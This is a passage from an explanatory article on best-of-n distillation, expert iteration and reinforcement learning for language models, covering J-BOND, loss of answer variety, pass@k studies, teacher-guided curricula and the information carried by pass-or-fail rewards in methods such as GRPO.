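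The practical version of the method, J-BOND, draws only three answers per prompt, one from the current model and two from a slowly updated average of its earlier versions. The current model's answer receives a penalty of ln(16) only if it scores below both of the others. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −ln(16)/4, which equals ln(0.5), the same value the exact method would give. On Google's Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at a given divergence than standard reinforcement learning did at any of four penalty strengths. These rewards came from a reward model, not from people. Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models.

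### Losing variety

A finite training set can omit some good answers. If 1% of the winners use an unusual but valid method of proof, a sample of 100 winners has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A model trained to match that sample closely may stop using the method, and later rounds can't select a method the model no longer uses. Breeders lose useful genes in the same way when they keep too few parents.

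Variety also disappears if perfect training continues for too many rounds. The equivalent n multiplies in every round, so the model eventually writes only the highest-scoring answers. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that the process converges as the rounds continue indefinitely, and describes the limit as the equilibrium of a game in which two models compete for the higher score.

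They also analyse a version that mixes the original model back in after each round. For example, a developer could make each answer's new probability proportional to

(its probability among the winners)^α × (its probability under the original model)^(1−α).

If αn is less than 1 and answers rarely repeat, the composition rule implies that the model levels off at best-of-N of the original, with N = (1−α)/(1−αn). With n = 4 and α = 0.2, N is 4, so even endless rounds of best-of-4 shift the answers by only 0.92 bits. With α = 0.24, N is 19. If αn is 1 or more, N keeps growing. Adding up the ceilings for every round would greatly overstate the gain when the mixing is strong.

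Yang and colleagues think repeated best-of-n distillation needs too many samples, so they developed an algorithm that directly searches for the equilibrium of a closely related game. In their tests, it performed as well as J-BOND or better.

Even without mixing, the gain stops early if the best answer is already common. If the original model gives the best answer with probability 1/10, the total shift can't exceed 3.3 bits, the same limit as in a single round. The ceilings for five rounds of best-of-4 add up to 10 bits, but two rounds already raise the answer's probability to 81%, and all five make it almost certain.

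### Going beyond the original model

If training only copied the winners for each prompt, five rounds of best-of-4 could make an answer at most 1,024 times as common. A problem that the model solves once in a million attempts would then be solved at most about once in a thousand. To improve faster, the model has to apply what it learned on other prompts.

Suppose some problems need one step of reasoning and others need ten different steps. The model gets each step right half the time, independently, so it solves half of the one-step problems but only one in 1,024 of the ten-step problems. One round of rejection sampling on the one-step problems has a ceiling of 1 bit. If the model learns all ten kinds of step and applies them to the ten-step problems, it will solve every one, a shift of 10 bits. Even if training raises the success rate of each step to only 75%, the pass rate on ten-step problems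 rises 58-fold, to 5.6%. The shift can exceed the ceiling because the model combines skills it learned separately, much as recombination combines genes in a sexual population.

Experiments on this question usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With a perfect checker, pass@k is also the accuracy of best-of-k, so a model that copied best-of-256 exactly would have a pass@1 equal to the original model's pass@256.

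Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that real training falls far short of this. They trained a model on competition maths with six reinforcement learning algorithms. On new problems from the same source, the trained models' pass@1 was about 43 percentage points below the original model's pass@256. The best and worst algorithms differed by little more than one point.

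Training also reduced the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts. The share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Across tests in maths, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with many. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

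Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for 25 GSM8K problems that the original model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and for 24 of them they found at least one solution with correct reasoning. Lower randomness explains only part of the loss, since the trained model improved slightly but remained behind when they raised its randomness to match the original's. Training on 32 samples per prompt instead of 8 also helped slightly.

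These experiments tested reinforcement learning, not expert iteration. Expert iteration may well have the same weakness, because both methods learn only from answers the model has written itself, but the results do not prove it. The models also generalised, since their pass@1 rose on new problems. They mostly became more reliable on problems the original model could sometimes solve.

Researchers still disagree about how general this pattern is (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, October 2026). *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that current training mostly preserves the range of problems a model can solve. But it cites others who argue that this applies only in fields where the original model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere.

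Training on a teacher's solutions does extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts they tested. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) achieved a similar result with very few examples from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every training problem 256 times to find the limit of what it could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning.

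Across five models and three maths tests, reinforcement learning alone lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points. With the teacher's solutions, the average rose by 9.8 points. This gain is consistent with the bound on selection because the teacher's solutions did not come from the models' own answers.

### Learning from failures

Expert iteration discards failed answers. This loses little information when passes are rare, but as the model improves, failures come to provide most of the information. The table splits the information in one pass-or-fail verdict the same way as the earlier table of bits per candidate.

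| Pass rate | Bits per candidate | From successes | From failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Estimates for reinforcement learning often assume 1 bit per episode, where an episode is one sampled answer and its reward. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses this figure for an experiment with 10,000 problems and 32 samples per problem, which gives 320,000 bits. It also estimates 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training episodes. With pass-or-fail rewards, these are upper limits that a run reaches only if every problem has a pass rate of 50%. If every pass rate were 90%, the 320,000 rewards would contain about 150,000 bits, of which 106,000 would come from failures. Expert iteration would use only the 44,000 bits from passes.

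Some people argue that training on successful answers should still be more efficient, because the model learns from every token rather than just one verdict. Ordinary text does contain far more information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage capacity for every token of its training text.

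But in expert iteration the model wrote the successful answers itself. The only new information is that they passed, which at a pass rate of 90% is 0.15 bits per answer, however long the answer is. Morris and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning. They calculate the useful information in k answers to a prompt as k times the entropy of the reward, and treat the rest of the text as noise.

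GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common method that also uses failures. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If nine answers out of ten pass, each success gets a weight of +0.33 and the failure gets −3. Training then makes the nine successes slightly more likely and the failure much less likely.

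Training on successes alone gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0. Subtracting the mean weight from all of them doesn't change the direction of the first training step on average, because pushing up all of a model's own answers equally leaves the distribution unchanged on average. But it does change the amount of noise. At pass rate w, the average squared weight is w for successes alone and w(1−w) after subtracting the mean.

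If passing and failing answers cause updates of similar size, training on successes alone needs about 1/(1−w) times as many samples as training on both to get an equally precise step, where w is the pass rate. This is ten times as many at a pass rate of 90%, twice as many at 50%, and almost the same number at 1%.

The calculation is consistent with a claim in the blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that repeatedly training a model on its own successes works less well than reinforcement learning. The post is explicitly speculative and cites no experiment for the claim. It argues that a model in supervised training learns many incidental details of the successful answers, which obscure the information about what made them succeed.

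Morris and colleagues compared the two kinds of training. With 13 trained parameters, supervised training reached 83% on GSM8K and reinforcement learning reached 91%. However, they used ready-made solutions for the supervised runs instead of the model's own successes, and they note that the results might differ for a model trained on its own answers. The experiment therefore does not show how much failures contribute.

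Even methods that use failures provide no training signal from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. Cai and colleagues note that when all the answers fail, subtracting the mean leaves every weight at zero. The same happens when all the answers pass. With eight answers per prompt, 92% of groups have identical rewards at a pass rate of 1% or 99%, compared with 43% at a pass rate of 90% and fewer than 1% at 50%. Replacing prompts that the model nearly always solves with ones it solves about half the time therefore makes far more of the samples useful.
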